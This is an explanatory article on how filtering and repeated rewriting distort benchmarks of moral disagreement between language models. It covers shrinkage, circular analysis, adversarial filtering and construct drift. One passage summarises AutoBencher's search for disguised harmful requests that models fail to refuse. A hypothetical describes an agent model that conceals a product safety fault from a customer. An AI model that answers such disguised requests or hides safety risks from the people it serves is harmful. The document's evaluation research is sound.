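If the builders run the kept dilemmas again, the average gap over many dilemmas should be close to zero, provided they subtract in the same order as in the first run. For example, if the first copy chose A more often on a dilemma in the first run, they should again subtract the second copy's share from the first copy's, even if the result is negative. If they average the sizes of the gaps and ignore their direction, they will get about 0.25, because sizes are never negative and so cannot cancel out.

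Asking more often in the first place also helps:

| Answers per model | Dilemmas on which identical, undecided models show a gap of at least 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 10.9% |
| 10 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 0.02% |

False gaps are most common when models are undecided. If both copies choose A 80 per cent of the time, five answers each give a false gap on 4.4 per cent of dilemmas, compared with 10.9 per cent if they choose A half the time. A filter based on few answers therefore tends to pick out dilemmas on which the models have no settled view.

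Real models are usually more consistent than a coin flip. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 everyday conflicts from an internet forum and asked each model three times who was at fault in each conflict. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict at least once on 3.9 per cent of the conflicts, and DeepSeek V3 on 13.4 per cent. If two of the three verdicts usually matched in those cases, two single answers from the same model would differ about 3 per cent of the time for GPT-4.1 and 9 per cent for DeepSeek. Two different models disagreed on between 23 and 37 per cent of the conflicts, depending on the pair, so noise could explain only a minority of the disagreement on this unfiltered set. However, the study used a temperature of 0.4, which makes answers less random, and noise would make up a larger share of the disagreement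 after filtering.

Ratings leave more room for noise. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations to rate responsibility and similar matters in health-care vignettes, ten times per condition, on five- or seven-point scales. The median model gave its most common rating 63 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the question. At 63 per cent, two ratings from the same model will differ at least 47 per cent of the time, though perhaps by only a point.

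### Estimating the true gap from the measured one

There is a standard formula for how much of a measured gap is likely to be real:

expected true gap = measured gap × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true gap between the two models across the scenarios in the pool. The noise variance, σ², is how much a measured gap would vary if the builders repeated the measurement. Both use signed gaps, which are positive when the first model favours A more. Statisticians call the correction shrinkage because it pulls the estimate towards zero.

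The formula assumes that the true gaps are normally distributed around zero, and that the noise is normally distributed with the same variance for every scenario and is unrelated to the true gap. The measured gap is the true gap plus noise, so its variance is τ² + σ² and its covariance with the true gap is τ². The best prediction of the true gap is the measured gap multiplied by that covariance and divided by that variance, which gives the formula. If one model favours A more on average, the builders should subtract that average difference first, shrink what remains and add the average back.

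As an example, suppose the models are close to undecided. A single answer, counted as 1 for A and 0 for B, then has a variance of 0.25. The share of A in five answers has a variance of 0.05, and the difference between two such shares has a variance of 0.1. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2, then τ² is 0.04 and the shrinkage factor is 0.04/0.14, or about 0.29. A measured gap of 0.6 points to a true gap of only 0.17. More answers per model, or a pool with larger real differences, would make the measurement more believable:

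| Answers per model | σ² | True gap expected if τ = 0.2 | True gap expected if τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

(Every row is for a measured gap of 0.6.)

To use the formula, the builders need the measured gaps for the whole pool, including the scenarios they discarded. They can estimate σ² from repeated answers and subtract it from the variance of the measured gaps to get τ². If they calculate τ² from only the kept scenarios, which all have large gaps, their estimate will be far too high and the formula will barely correct anything.

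The filter's threshold does not appear in the formula, so as long as the assumptions hold, a gap of 0.6 gets the same estimate whether it barely passed the filter or passed easily. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows, in a closely related case, that the overstatement in selected measurements taken at face value grows as the threshold rises, while the overstatement in the shrunken estimates disappears. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) reports the same pattern in 10,000 simulated experiments selected for statistical significance, where the face-value estimates were too high and the shrunken ones were right on average.

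But in that simulation, the researchers knew the true distribution of effects. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019), which is about trials in which companies compare two versions of a product, calls it a strong assumption that true effects follow a bell curve. If very large effects are more common than a bell curve predicts, large measurements need less shrinking.

The pool of 1,000 scenarios at the start of this section is an extreme case of this, with no gap on most scenarios and a huge one on a few. The formula's shrinkage factor for that pool is about 0.41, so it turns a measured gap of 0.6 into 0.24 and one of 1 into 0.41. The true gaps average 0.16 and 0.76. A measured gap of 0.6 is usually noise while a gap of 1 is nearly always real, so no single factor can correct both. *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly warns that shrinkage can underrate an option that is far better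 than the rest. A pool of ethical dilemmas might well resemble the 1,000-scenario pool if models agree on most dilemmas and disagree sharply on a few.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the correction on real language models. They had Qwen models write four new versions of their own instructions at a time, and picked the version that scored best on a small set of tasks. They also scored every version on 600 tasks not used in the choice. When the small set had 16 tasks, the winner's real lead over the average of its group was 1 to 51 per cent of its measured lead, depending on the model and the task. The measured leads were too large by 5 points on average, and shrinkage brought the average lead to within 0.6 points of the right value.

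The shrinkage factor estimated from any single run was much less reliable. For a benchmark, this suggests using the formula to correct an average over many scenarios, and running more trials to find out whether models really disagree on one dilemma.

### Agreement below chance

Filtering also distorts figures for how often models agree. Suppose three models answer yes or no to every scenario, and the builders drop the scenarios on which all three give the same answer. On each remaining scenario, two models give one answer and the third gives the other, so exactly one of the three pairs agrees. The average agreement between two models on the finished test is therefore one third, however similar the models are. This is lower than the one half expected if the models answered by coin flip and no scenarios were dropped.

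Suppose the three models were unanimous on 85 per cent of the pool. An average pair would then agree on 90 per cent of it, made up of the unanimous 85 per cent and a third of the remaining 15 per cent. On the filtered test, the same pair agrees 33 per cent of the time, which looks like active opposition.

The filter also makes the pairs' agreement rates add up to 100 per cent, so a higher rate for one pair means a lower combined rate for the other two. Suppose two of the models come from the same developer and agree on 70 per cent of the filtered scenarios. The third model can then agree with each of them on only 15 per cent, on average, which makes it look contrarian. In the unfiltered pool, the two related models agree on 95.5 per cent of scenarios, and the third agrees with each of them on about 87 per cent. Even if all three models answer at random, filtering changes the correlation between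 any two of them from zero to −0.33.

With a larger panel, the filter no longer fixes the level of agreement, but the split on each scenario still limits it. If one model out of twelve dissents, 55 of the 66 pairs agree, and if the panel splits six against six, 30 agree. The table gives the possible range of agreement for panels of different sizes. The last column shows how panel size affects another common statistic, the share of scenarios on which at least one pair of models differs.

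| Models on the panel | Pairs | Average agreement after dropping unanimous scenarios | Chance that some pair differs, if each pair has a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 3 | 33% | 6% |
| 5 | 10 | 40–60% | 18% |
| 12 | 66 | 45–83% | 74% |

### What 220,000 scenarios out of 300,000 means

At least two of Zhang and colleagues' twelve models differed on 220,000 scenarios, 73 per cent of the total. The share can be this high even if any given pair rarely differs, because twelve models form 66 pairs. If each pair had a 2 per cent chance of differing on a scenario, independently of the others, at least one pair would differ on about 74 per cent of scenarios (1 − 0.98⁶⁶).

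That calculation is only an illustration, because the pairs are not independent. The 66 pairs come from just twelve answers, and a single unusual answer can make one model differ from the other eleven. If each model independently has a 10 per cent chance of giving the same unusual answer, some pair differs on 72 per cent of scenarios, close to the 73 per cent above, but any two given models differ on 18 per cent. Without assuming independence, we can infer from the 73 per cent only that the average pair differs on at least 1.1 per cent of scenarios, the rate if only one pair differed whenever any did. A table with a separate rate for each of the 66 pairs would be far more useful to someone choosing between two models.

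A large panel protects against noise if the filter uses the standard deviation. If the models were identical and their scores on a value scattered randomly around the same point with an SD of 1, twelve models would reach the threshold of 1.5 by chance on only about 0.5 per cent of scenarios, treating the scores as continuous. Two models would reach it on about 3.4 per cent, because their scores need only be 3 points apart. Unless the scores are much noisier than this, random scatter cannot explain most of the 70,000 scenarios on which the full panel diverged widely. The sets that Zhang and colleagues built for pairs of models, such as o3 and o4-mini, are more vulnerable to noise.

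### The same mistake in brain research

Neuroscientists argued publicly about this kind of error in 2009. A functional MRI scan measures activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers cannot discuss every voxel, so they pick the interesting ones. They make the error when they use the same measurements both to choose the voxels and to report how strong the effect is.

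Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this circular analysis, or "double dipping". They read all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42 per cent of them. Another 14 per cent did not give enough detail to tell. They also distinguish two selection biases, "selective reporting of accurate results" and the distortion of estimates by noise. In a filtered benchmark, the first corresponds to over-representation and the second to noise.

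To show how large the distortion can be, they used brain scans of people who were looking at pictures of objects and judging either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. A program then tried to work out from the brain activity which kind of object a person was seeing and which judgment they were making. When the researchers chose the voxels using all the data, the program was more than 90 per cent accurate at both, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It did equally well on random numbers. When they chose the voxels from separate data, its accuracy fell to chance on the random numbers and on the kind of judgment, but only to about 75 per cent on the kind of object. The circular results alone could not have shown that one finding was partly real and the other was an illusion.

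The error can also affect comparisons that were not directly used in the selection. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under D, then selected voxels that were more active under A than D. In the selected voxels, the region seemed more active under A than B. The false positive rate for that comparison was 20%, when it should have been 5%. Something similar could happen in an ethics benchmark if its builders kept the dilemmas on which one model chose honesty and another did not. The first model would then tend to look more honest than a third model that was not used in the selection, even if the first and third were identical.

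Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, examined studies of brain activity and personality, some of which had reported correlations above 0.8. Brain scans and questionnaires don't give the same reading every time, so Vul and colleagues used typical figures for their reliability to calculate that even a perfect relationship should produce a measured correlation of no more than about 0.74. They asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had done their analysis, and 53 per cent had chosen voxels for their correlation with the personality measure and then reported the correlation in those same voxels. Most of the implausibly high correlations came from these papers.

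Vul and colleagues repeated the procedure with random numbers for ten imaginary people and 10,000 voxels, and got very high correlations. With ten people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to pass the test they used, so every voxel that passed was bound to have a high one. Zhang and colleagues' filter similarly sets a minimum level of disagreement between models for the scenarios it keeps.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mostly blamed small samples combined with very strict thresholds. In the coin-flipping example, if the builders still ask five times but require a gap of 1, the filter keeps only 0.2 per cent of the dilemmas instead of 10.9 per cent, but each one it keeps shows a gap of 1 although the true gap is zero. A stricter threshold lets fewer false gaps through, but those that pass are larger, so it can't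 replace asking more often.

### The winner's curse on leaderboards

Statisticians call another form of the noise problem the winner's curse. In an auction for something whose worth is uncertain, such as an oil field, the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated its value the most. Likewise, the model at the top of a leaderboard is often one that was lucky with the questions.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 14 benchmarks, most of them about coding, customer service and following instructions. They split each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves 200 times, each time finding the best model on one half and scoring it again on the other. On average, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 percentage points. A correction based on resampling the tasks reduced the error to 0.73 points. On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified,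 a coding benchmark, they estimate that the two leaders' shared score of 79.2 per cent is 0.9 points too high. Of the 13 records set on that benchmark in 2025, 7 beat the previous record by less than 0.9 points.

A filter for ethical dilemmas can exaggerate differences far more than this, as with the two identical models and their gap of 0.64, because less averaging comes before the selection. A leaderboard ranks models by scores averaged over hundreds of tasks, so most of the luck has already cancelled out. A disagreement filter makes a separate decision about each scenario, often from one answer per model. The largest correction that Xu and colleagues found, 3.86 points, was for a set of only 50 tasks, and they calculate that halving the winner's inflation takes about four times as many tasks. Likewise, the builders have to ask each model four times as often to halve the noise in the gap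 on a single dilemma.

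## What changes when scenarios are rewritten over several rounds?

A disagreement filter can only select from existing dilemmas. Builders who find too few divisive dilemmas can rewrite the ones they have. In each *refinement round*, they write several variants of a scenario, test them on the panel and keep the version that divides the panel most. The next round starts from that version.

Disagreement produced by several rounds of rewriting is more genuine than disagreement found by a single pass of selection, because real changes add up from round to round and sampling noise does not. However, the models end up disagreeing about a different scenario from the one the builders first wrote.

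### Three rounds with two models

Suppose two models answer a scenario the same way, so the gap between them is zero. The builders write ten variants, each of which changes the true gap by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise in the answers shifts each measured gap by another random amount, also with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is about what 50 answers per model would give if both models are nearly undecided. The builders keep the variant on which the first model appears to favour option A most strongly compared with the second.

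The ten measured gaps have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. The largest of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning variant has a measured gap of about 0.22. Real changes and noise vary equally in this example, so the shrinkage formula halves the measured gap to give a true gap of about 0.11.

The second round starts from that variant. The builders collect new answers for the ten new versions, so the chance error that raised the first winner's score does not carry over. The best new version measures about 0.22 above its starting point, and again half of the increase is real.

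| After round | Measured gap | True gap | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 75% |

Noise adds the same 0.11 to the measured gap however many rounds the builders run, while the true gap grows each time. If they put the final version to both models again, the gap falls from 0.44 to 0.33 and stays there. (The growth has to slow down eventually, because a gap cannot exceed 1.)

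Most of this gain comes from building on earlier winners. If the builders wrote all thirty variants at once and kept the best, they would measure a gap of 0.29, of which 0.14 would be real. That is less than half the real gap that three rounds of ten produce. *Automating Benchmark Design* (2025) reports a similar advantage in practice. In its system, BeTaL, a language model adjusts a benchmark's settings to reach a chosen level of difficulty. BeTaL, which uses feedback from earlier rounds, came much closer to the target than methods that picked the best of several attempts. The same kind of search can target disagreement between models instead of difficulty.

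If the builders in the toy model collect five answers per model instead of 50, the measured gap after three rounds is 0.60, but the true gap is only 0.14. Collecting fewer answers makes the procedure appear to work better, even though more than three quarters of the measured gap is noise.

Builders can tell whether rewriting changes the true gap between models by tracking the measured gap from round to round. If rewriting never changed the true gap, builders using 50 answers per model would measure a gap of about 0.15 after both the first and third rounds. A measured gap that keeps growing on fresh answers is a sign that the true gap is changing.

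The final wording is also unusual. If the builders picked a variant at random in each round, the true gap after three rounds would average zero, and only about 3 in 100 scenarios would reach 0.33. Rewriting can turn 100 dilemmas on which the two models agreed completely into a benchmark with an average gap of 0.33. In the original 100, there would have been no real disagreement for a filter to keep.

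The effect of rewriting depends heavily on how the rewrites are selected. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rewrote test prompts to look more like requests from real users, using a classifier to score their realism. Targeted rewriting raised the share classified as realistic from 14.8 to 26.4 per cent, while random rewriting raised it only to 15.1 per cent. The targeted rewrites were also about 6 per cent shorter, which is harmless in itself but shows that a search for one property can change others.

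### What can drift along the way

In a made-up example, a man asks a chatbot whether to tell his sister that her novel is bad. The variant selected in the first round adds that she plans to quit her job to finish it. In the second round, she is about to remortgage her house. In the third, she has recently recovered from depression and says that only his praise keeps her going.

Each change is small and plausible, and the models may really disagree on the last version. But the first version sets honesty against kindness, while the last also tests how a model responds when someone may be in danger. If one developer has trained its model to be especially careful about mental health, their disagreement will partly reflect that training, and a benchmark that reports it as a difference in honesty will mislead readers. This is *construct drift*, a change in what a test measures caused by changes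 to its items.

We can predict some forms of drift from how the loop works. Details that raise the stakes and forceful wording can both change a model's answer a lot, which gives the loop larger differences to select from. We should therefore expect refined dilemmas to become more extreme.

We should also expect rewritten scenarios to gather near the point where models begin to refuse, because a refusal from one model and a full answer from another usually count as a large difference. Some indirect evidence supports this, such as how rarely Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with requests in the set that Zhang and colleagues filtered. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, used a ten-round search to find kinds of harmful request that models fail to refuse. The search found disguised requests, such as questions about past disasters that were really about how to repeat them. One was about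 how to use an interpretation of quantum mechanics to persuade people that their bad actions have no consequences. That search rewarded harmful answers rather than differences between models, so it only suggests what a search for disagreement might find.

Changes in the skill an item tests have been easier to measure, because some tests describe that skill clearly. *ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) rewrote items from three existing tests, of school mathematics, common sense and the refusal of harmful requests, in three rounds with five rewrites each. A language model described the skill each original item tested, then checked whether the final version still tested it. Between 90.6 and 91.4 per cent of the rewritten items passed, depending on the test. Human experts approved a higher share, 95 of 100 mathematics items.

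One of the failures began as a multiplication and subtraction word problem about distances in a fantasy story. The rewritten version also required division and left out a time needed to solve it. The generator's instructions described the original skill correctly, and an automatic check still let the item through. Such a check would be harder for an ethics dilemma, because there is no correct answer to verify and the boundary between "honesty against kindness" and a neighbouring conflict is vague.

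The range of topics may also narrow. Liu and colleagues gave the generator the three most successful rewrites as examples for the next round, which is a sensible way to make the process more efficient. But if stories about dying relatives divide a panel of models, a generator given three of them will probably write more. Builders can limit this by working on each scenario separately, though they may still select similar plot twists repeatedly.

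Repeated rewriting can also build the quirks of particular panel members into the test. Researchers have measured this effect in detail, mostly in tests of language understanding from before chatbots were widely used.

### Tests of language built against models

*Adversarial filtering*, an older method related to the refinement loop, uses a model to make a test harder for models. *SWAG* (2018) used it for a multiple-choice test of common sense. Each question described an event from a video and offered four possible next events, one real and three written by a program. The researchers used simple classifiers to find the machine-written endings that were easy to spot, then replaced them. They repeated this until the classifiers' accuracy fell from 60 per cent to nearly chance.

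Then Google released BERT, a much stronger language model, which soon scored over 86 per cent on SWAG, almost as high as people. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT still got 74.8 per cent right when given only the four endings, without the description of the event, so most of its success did not depend on understanding what had happened. The machine-written endings had a style that BERT could detect and the filter's simpler classifiers could not, so more rounds of filtering with those classifiers would not have removed it.

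For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues used a better text generator, with the large version of BERT as the filter, and added passages from online how-to articles. The new test had 70,000 questions. People scored 95.6 per cent, and guessing would give 25. BERT scored 47.3 per cent, the best result of any model, even though it had served as the filter. An older model that had scored 59 per cent on SWAG scored 33.3 on HellaSwag. A test tuned against one model can therefore be hard for all of them, and other models may score even lower than the one it was tuned against.

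The filter also made some questions too hard for people by leaving them without a clear answer. On the video descriptions, BERT's accuracy fell to 25.5 per cent, but human accuracy was only 60 per cent because some of the "wrong" endings were reasonable. The researchers had people find these endings and replaced them over several rounds, which raised human accuracy to 94 per cent. Builders who use a similar loop for ethics dilemmas want questions without a clear answer, so they lack this safeguard unless they decide in advance which changes are unacceptable.

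*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a model can tell if a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a short passage. Paid writers composed the statements, saw immediately how a model classified them and tried again until the model made a mistake or they ran out of attempts. Other people then checked that the model was wrong. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the new data, and had the writers try to fool that one.

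Writers found it harder to make the models err in the second round than in the first. The share of their statements that led to a confirmed model error fell from 18.3 per cent to 8.1 per cent, and the average number of attempts they needed per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

The writers' methods changed too. An expert labelled 500 items from each round by the kind of reasoning they required:

| Kind of reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
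|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and quantities | 38% | 32% | 10% |
| Names and references | 13% | 20% | 18% |
| Synonyms, antonyms and other word meanings | 13% | 21% | 27% |
| Wordplay and other tricks | 22% | 20% | 27% |

The paper's text gives 17 per cent for numbers and 31 per cent for word meanings in round 3. The changes between rounds directly measure how content drifts over a loop, but the third round is hard to interpret because the researchers also added new sources, such as news, fiction and court transcripts. The first two rounds both used Wikipedia passages, and the changes between them are smaller. A model's score on the first round reflects arithmetic with dates more than its score on the second does, though both rounds have the same test name.

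### When more rounds stop helping

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked how far such a process can go in principle. In their basic model, developers train a program on the current data until its error rate is at most ε above the best possible. People then find the cases in the target population that the program gets wrong and add them to the data for the next round. The aim is to bring the error rate on the whole target population well below ε.

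After three rounds, a majority vote of the three resulting programs has an error rate on the order of ε², provided that a perfect program is possible and the starting data resemble the target population. If ε is 10 per cent, ε² is 1 per cent. Further rounds may not help much, because later programs may get wrong what earlier ones got right. Shirali and colleagues prove that in the worst case the error stays at or above ε²/8 however many rounds follow. In their simulations with one set of photographs and one of sentences, the error also levelled off above zero. A more complicated design with nine rounds of data collection can reduce the error to the order of ε³, but they doubt that many organizations could manage it.

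Shirali and colleagues' result on unreliable labels is closer to the situation in ethics. Suppose 5 per cent of the cases have labels chosen by coin flip. Any program will get about half of these wrong, which is 2.5 per cent of all cases. If it also gets 1 per cent of all cases wrong for ordinary reasons, about 71 per cent of its errors come from the coin-flip cases, and the next round collects these errors. They prove that when the share of random labels is larger than ε, cases with random labels make up a substantial part of the benchmark for many rounds.

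The theory applies to programs that learn from the collected cases. A panel of finished chatbots learns nothing between refinement rounds, so the three-round limit and the lower bound on error don't carry over. The tendency to select unreliable cases plausibly does carry over, because false gaps are most common when chatbots are undecided.

### Are the panel's members treated like other models?

The first round of *Adversarial NLI* is a clear example of unequal treatment. The writers had to fool BERT, and the test included only items that it got wrong, so it scored 0. RoBERTa, a similar model from Facebook that had learned the task from the same data, scored 47.6 per cent. On two ordinary tests of the same skill, the models were 1 to 4 points apart.

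In the second round, a version of RoBERTa replaced the previous model as the target. It scored 19.3 per cent on that round's test, while a basic BERT scored 28.9. Nie and colleagues note that BERT does better than RoBERTa whenever RoBERTa was the target. Ranking models by this test alone would therefore place RoBERTa below BERT, even though RoBERTa is the stronger model.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem systematically. They took 18 language models and four existing tests, two of them about whether one sentence follows from another and two about common sense. Each model in turn played the adversary, meaning the model used to make the test harder:

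1. The researchers gave the adversary some brief training on the task and recorded how it represented each test question internally.
2. They trained 64 simple classifiers on those representations, each with a different random part of the training data.
3. They removed every test question that at least three quarters of the classifiers got right.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until a round had few easy examples left to remove.

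Filtering produced 18 versions of each test, one per adversary. The researchers then fully trained all 18 models and scored each one on every version. They repeated the training and filtering three times with different random choices and averaged the results.

Filtering with stronger adversaries made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, one of the tests about sentences, most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing.

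The models' rankings depended on which model was used as the adversary to filter the questions. On the two tests about sentences, strong adversaries scrambled the order. On the two tests of common sense, better models still tended to come out ahead, but the exact order varied with the adversary. Phang and colleagues suggest that part of this may be due to the scores being close together, because once they all lie between 35 and 45 per cent, a handful of questions can move a model several places.

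The adversaries themselves usually ranked several places lower on tests filtered by their own base versions than on the full test, and they never ranked higher. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. If noise were the only cause, some models should have moved up.

HellaSwag is consistent with this, even though BERT was the filter and still came first. BERT may have had a larger lead on an unfiltered version of the same questions and lost only part of it by being the filter. A panel member's rank can therefore look normal even when the selection lowered its score.

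The filtering also favoured questions that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each question in the tests about sentences, and the original builders had kept only questions on which at least three labellers agreed, so average agreement could not fall below 60 per cent. On MNLI, filtering with the strongest adversary lowered it from 88.5 per cent to 73.2 per cent, more than halfway to that minimum. Agreement was about 91 per cent on the questions that the filter removed in its first pass. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of the contested questions were difficult, how many were ambiguous and how many had the wrong label.

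They suggest using several different adversaries to spread the disadvantage, but expect that this would not solve the problem of contested questions, because it appeared with every adversary. They also advise against using the adversary's score to judge how hard a test is. The same reasoning supports checking a refined benchmark on models that had no part in building it.

These studies used filters that lower scores, whereas a refinement loop for ethics scenarios increases disagreement among the models on its panel. The unfairness would therefore be that a panel model looks more extreme than an equally opinionated model outside the panel, because the loop searched for wordings on which the panel model disagrees with the others.

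### Why a later model can look moderate

The toy model shows how this affects a newcomer. Suppose both original models chose option A half the time on the first version of the scenario, and they react to rewording independently and equally strongly. After three rounds, with a true gap of 0.33, the first model chooses A about 66 per cent of the time and the second about 34 per cent.

A third model comes out a year later. It also chooses A 50 per cent of the time on the original wording, and rewording shifts its answers just as strongly. If those shifts are unrelated to the other two models' shifts, it will still choose A about half the time on average in the final scenarios, because those wordings were selected for their effect on the other two.

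Even a close relative of a panel member looks milder. Suppose the newcomer's reactions have a correlation of 0.8 with the first model's and 0.3 with the second's. Its expected movement away from 50 per cent is

½ × (0.8 − 0.3) × 0.33 ≈ 0.08

so it chooses A about 58 per cent of the time. A reader who compares it with its relative at 66 per cent might conclude that the developer has made its new model more balanced. If the builders ran the loop again with the newcomer on the panel, it would look as extreme as the others did.

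This applies only to the part of the difference that rewriting created. A new model with a strong general preference for A will still show it. Some later models that look moderate really are, since developers do change how their models behave. But scores on scenarios tuned to an earlier panel cannot show whether a later model is moderate or only looks that way because the scenarios were tuned to other models. SWAG is a partial precedent, because its questions were hard for the classifiers used to shape them and much easier for a model that arrived later.

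### Automatic systems that separate models

Language models can now write the variants, score them and decide what to try next, so a loop that once needed hundreds of paid writers can run in an afternoon. The systems reward different things, and their designers built them for different reasons.

Li and colleagues built *AutoBencher* because existing tests tend to rank models in the same order, and a new test that repeats the order reveals little. GPT-4 proposes topics, such as an episode in economic history, and writes questions from Wikipedia articles that the tested models cannot access. It proposes five topics in each of eight rounds, using information about which earlier topics produced low scores. The system then chooses the topic with the highest total of three measures: how hard the questions are for the best model, how widely the models' scores are spread, and how much their ranking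 differs from the usual one. Li and colleagues want a wide spread because a little noise can reverse the order of nearly tied models.

The feedback between rounds concerns only difficulty, since measuring the other two criteria would mean running all 17 models every time. The results show that a harder test does not necessarily separate models better. In history, the best model's error rate was 10 per cent on existing tests, 26 per cent on AutoBencher's questions without feedback between rounds, and 44 per cent with it. The average distance of the models' scores from their mean rose much less, from 3.1 points to 3.7 and then 4.2. In mathematics, that distance fell from 17.8 points on existing tests to 12.2.

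The search found surprising rankings. Google's Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average on existing economics tests but sixteenth on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford, while a small open model rose from eighth to second. Li and colleagues wrote several hundred new questions after choosing a topic, so luck with the first 50 is unlikely to explain the result. But they chose Fordism partly because it upset the usual order, so Gemini's fall reveals a gap in its knowledge but doesn't measure its grasp of economics. They warn users to check surprising results by hand and recommend using such tests alongside those made by people.

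*ArenaBencher* rewrites questions for a different reason. Many test questions have leaked onto the internet and into training data, so models may have memorized the answers. Liu and colleagues wanted to replace the questions without targeting any one model, because the other models may find such rewrites easy. For each item, they drew three of their six models and kept the rewrites on which those three did worst on average. They used each model equally often.

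They report that the updated tests separate models better and treat them more fairly, but the two measures, as defined, cannot both improve. "Separability" is the average distance of the models' accuracies from the mean, and "fairness" is 100 per cent minus the average distance of their failure rates from the mean. Because a failure rate is 100 per cent minus accuracy, the two average distances are equal, and separability and fairness always add up to 100. In the standard version of the system, separability fell on all three tests, for example from 15.2 to 12.2 in mathematics, as one would expect from a loop that rewards failures the models share. Such a loop avoids singling out one model in the panel, but it is a poor way to find dilemmas that divide the panel.

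*MetaBench-Harness* (2026) directly rewards benchmarks that divide models. A language model repeatedly revises the program that generates a benchmark, guided by a record of earlier attempts. The reward rises with the difference between models' scores and falls with their average score, to favour tests that are both discriminating and hard. Only the reward for difference makes sense for dilemmas without right answers, and it is less constrained there. A mathematics question can separate models only if at least one of them gets it wrong, but any oddity of wording can lead two models to make different ethical choices.

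To save money, *EvalBuilder* (2026) has a language model build a small test that should rank models the same way as a much more expensive one. The language model can study how a set of visible models performed on the original test and can rewrite both the tasks and the scoring rules. Changing the scoring rules adds another way for the test to drift, since repeated rewriting could widen the gaps between models without changing any questions. To guard against this, *EvalBuilder* targets agreement with an outside result instead of the largest possible gap, and checks the finished test on models that were unavailable during construction.

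*Raising the Bar* (2024) applies adaptive testing to values. Its starting point is a method that chooses the next item separately for each model, so as to learn as much as possible from the answer. The information an item provides is

F = c² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the estimated probability that the model's answer will be in line with human values, and c is how sharply the item distinguishes models that conform to those values from models that do not. The product p × (1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so for equal values of c, an item that the model is as likely to pass as to fail provides about five times as much information as one it passes 95 per cent of the time. This is an efficient way to locate a model on a scale. But each model then faces the items on which its own behaviour is least certain, so the raw pass rates of two models are not comparable, and any comparison depends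 on the statistical model that places their different items on a common scale.

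## Is the disagreement that remains about ethics?

Asking models the same question many times removes most of the sampling noise. A difference that remains is real, but it may have nothing to do with values.

Suppose two models work as support agents for a company that has sold faulty heaters and wants to hide the fault. In every run, one model warns the customer and the other doesn't. The second model may put loyalty to the company above the customer's safety. Or it may have failed to find the messaging tool, refused to take part, or written a warning that the judge model missed. A disagreement filter would keep the scenario in all of these cases.

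In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin questioned the validity of one of the most-cited tests in the field. They concluded that people who build such tests need a clear understanding of ethics and of how it relates to what they can observe. Several recent experiments instead change something that should be morally irrelevant and measure how much the scores move.

### Wording, stray details and the order of the options

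Shaw and colleagues put irrelevant stories before dilemmas. They chose 30 short texts and 30 photographs from collections that people had already rated for pleasantness, with a third of each pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. They left out any story with a moral and anything that might excuse a person's behaviour, such as a death in the family. In MoralChoice, the word "Later" separated the story from the dilemma.

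The small Llama model's 30-point drop on clear cases is the difference between its results with an unpleasant story and with no story. When the baseline was a neutral story instead, such as one about getting ready for work, the largest drop for any model was about 9 points. So at least 20 points of Llama's drop came from adding a story, whatever its mood.

In another of their tests, mood affected whether the models called everyday actions good, acceptable or wrong. A small Gemma model was 48 points more likely to answer "wrong" with unpleasant stories than with no story, and 53 points more likely than with neutral stories.

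The third test, which used 250 personal conflicts from an internet forum, matters most for comparing models. Stories shifted the probabilities of the verdicts by up to 28 points on average, often in different directions for different models, but the moral values the models mentioned in their reasoning did not change significantly. If a stray detail moves one model 15 points towards blaming someone and another 15 points away, it creates a gap of 30 points between models that had agreed, and a refinement loop that happened to add such a detail would keep it.

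GPT-4.1 was the only large model in the study, and newer ones may be steadier. But the problem also occurs without added stories. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings became significantly less similar to people's, by amounts that varied from model to model. Two models that look equally close to human opinion on one wording may therefore look different on another.

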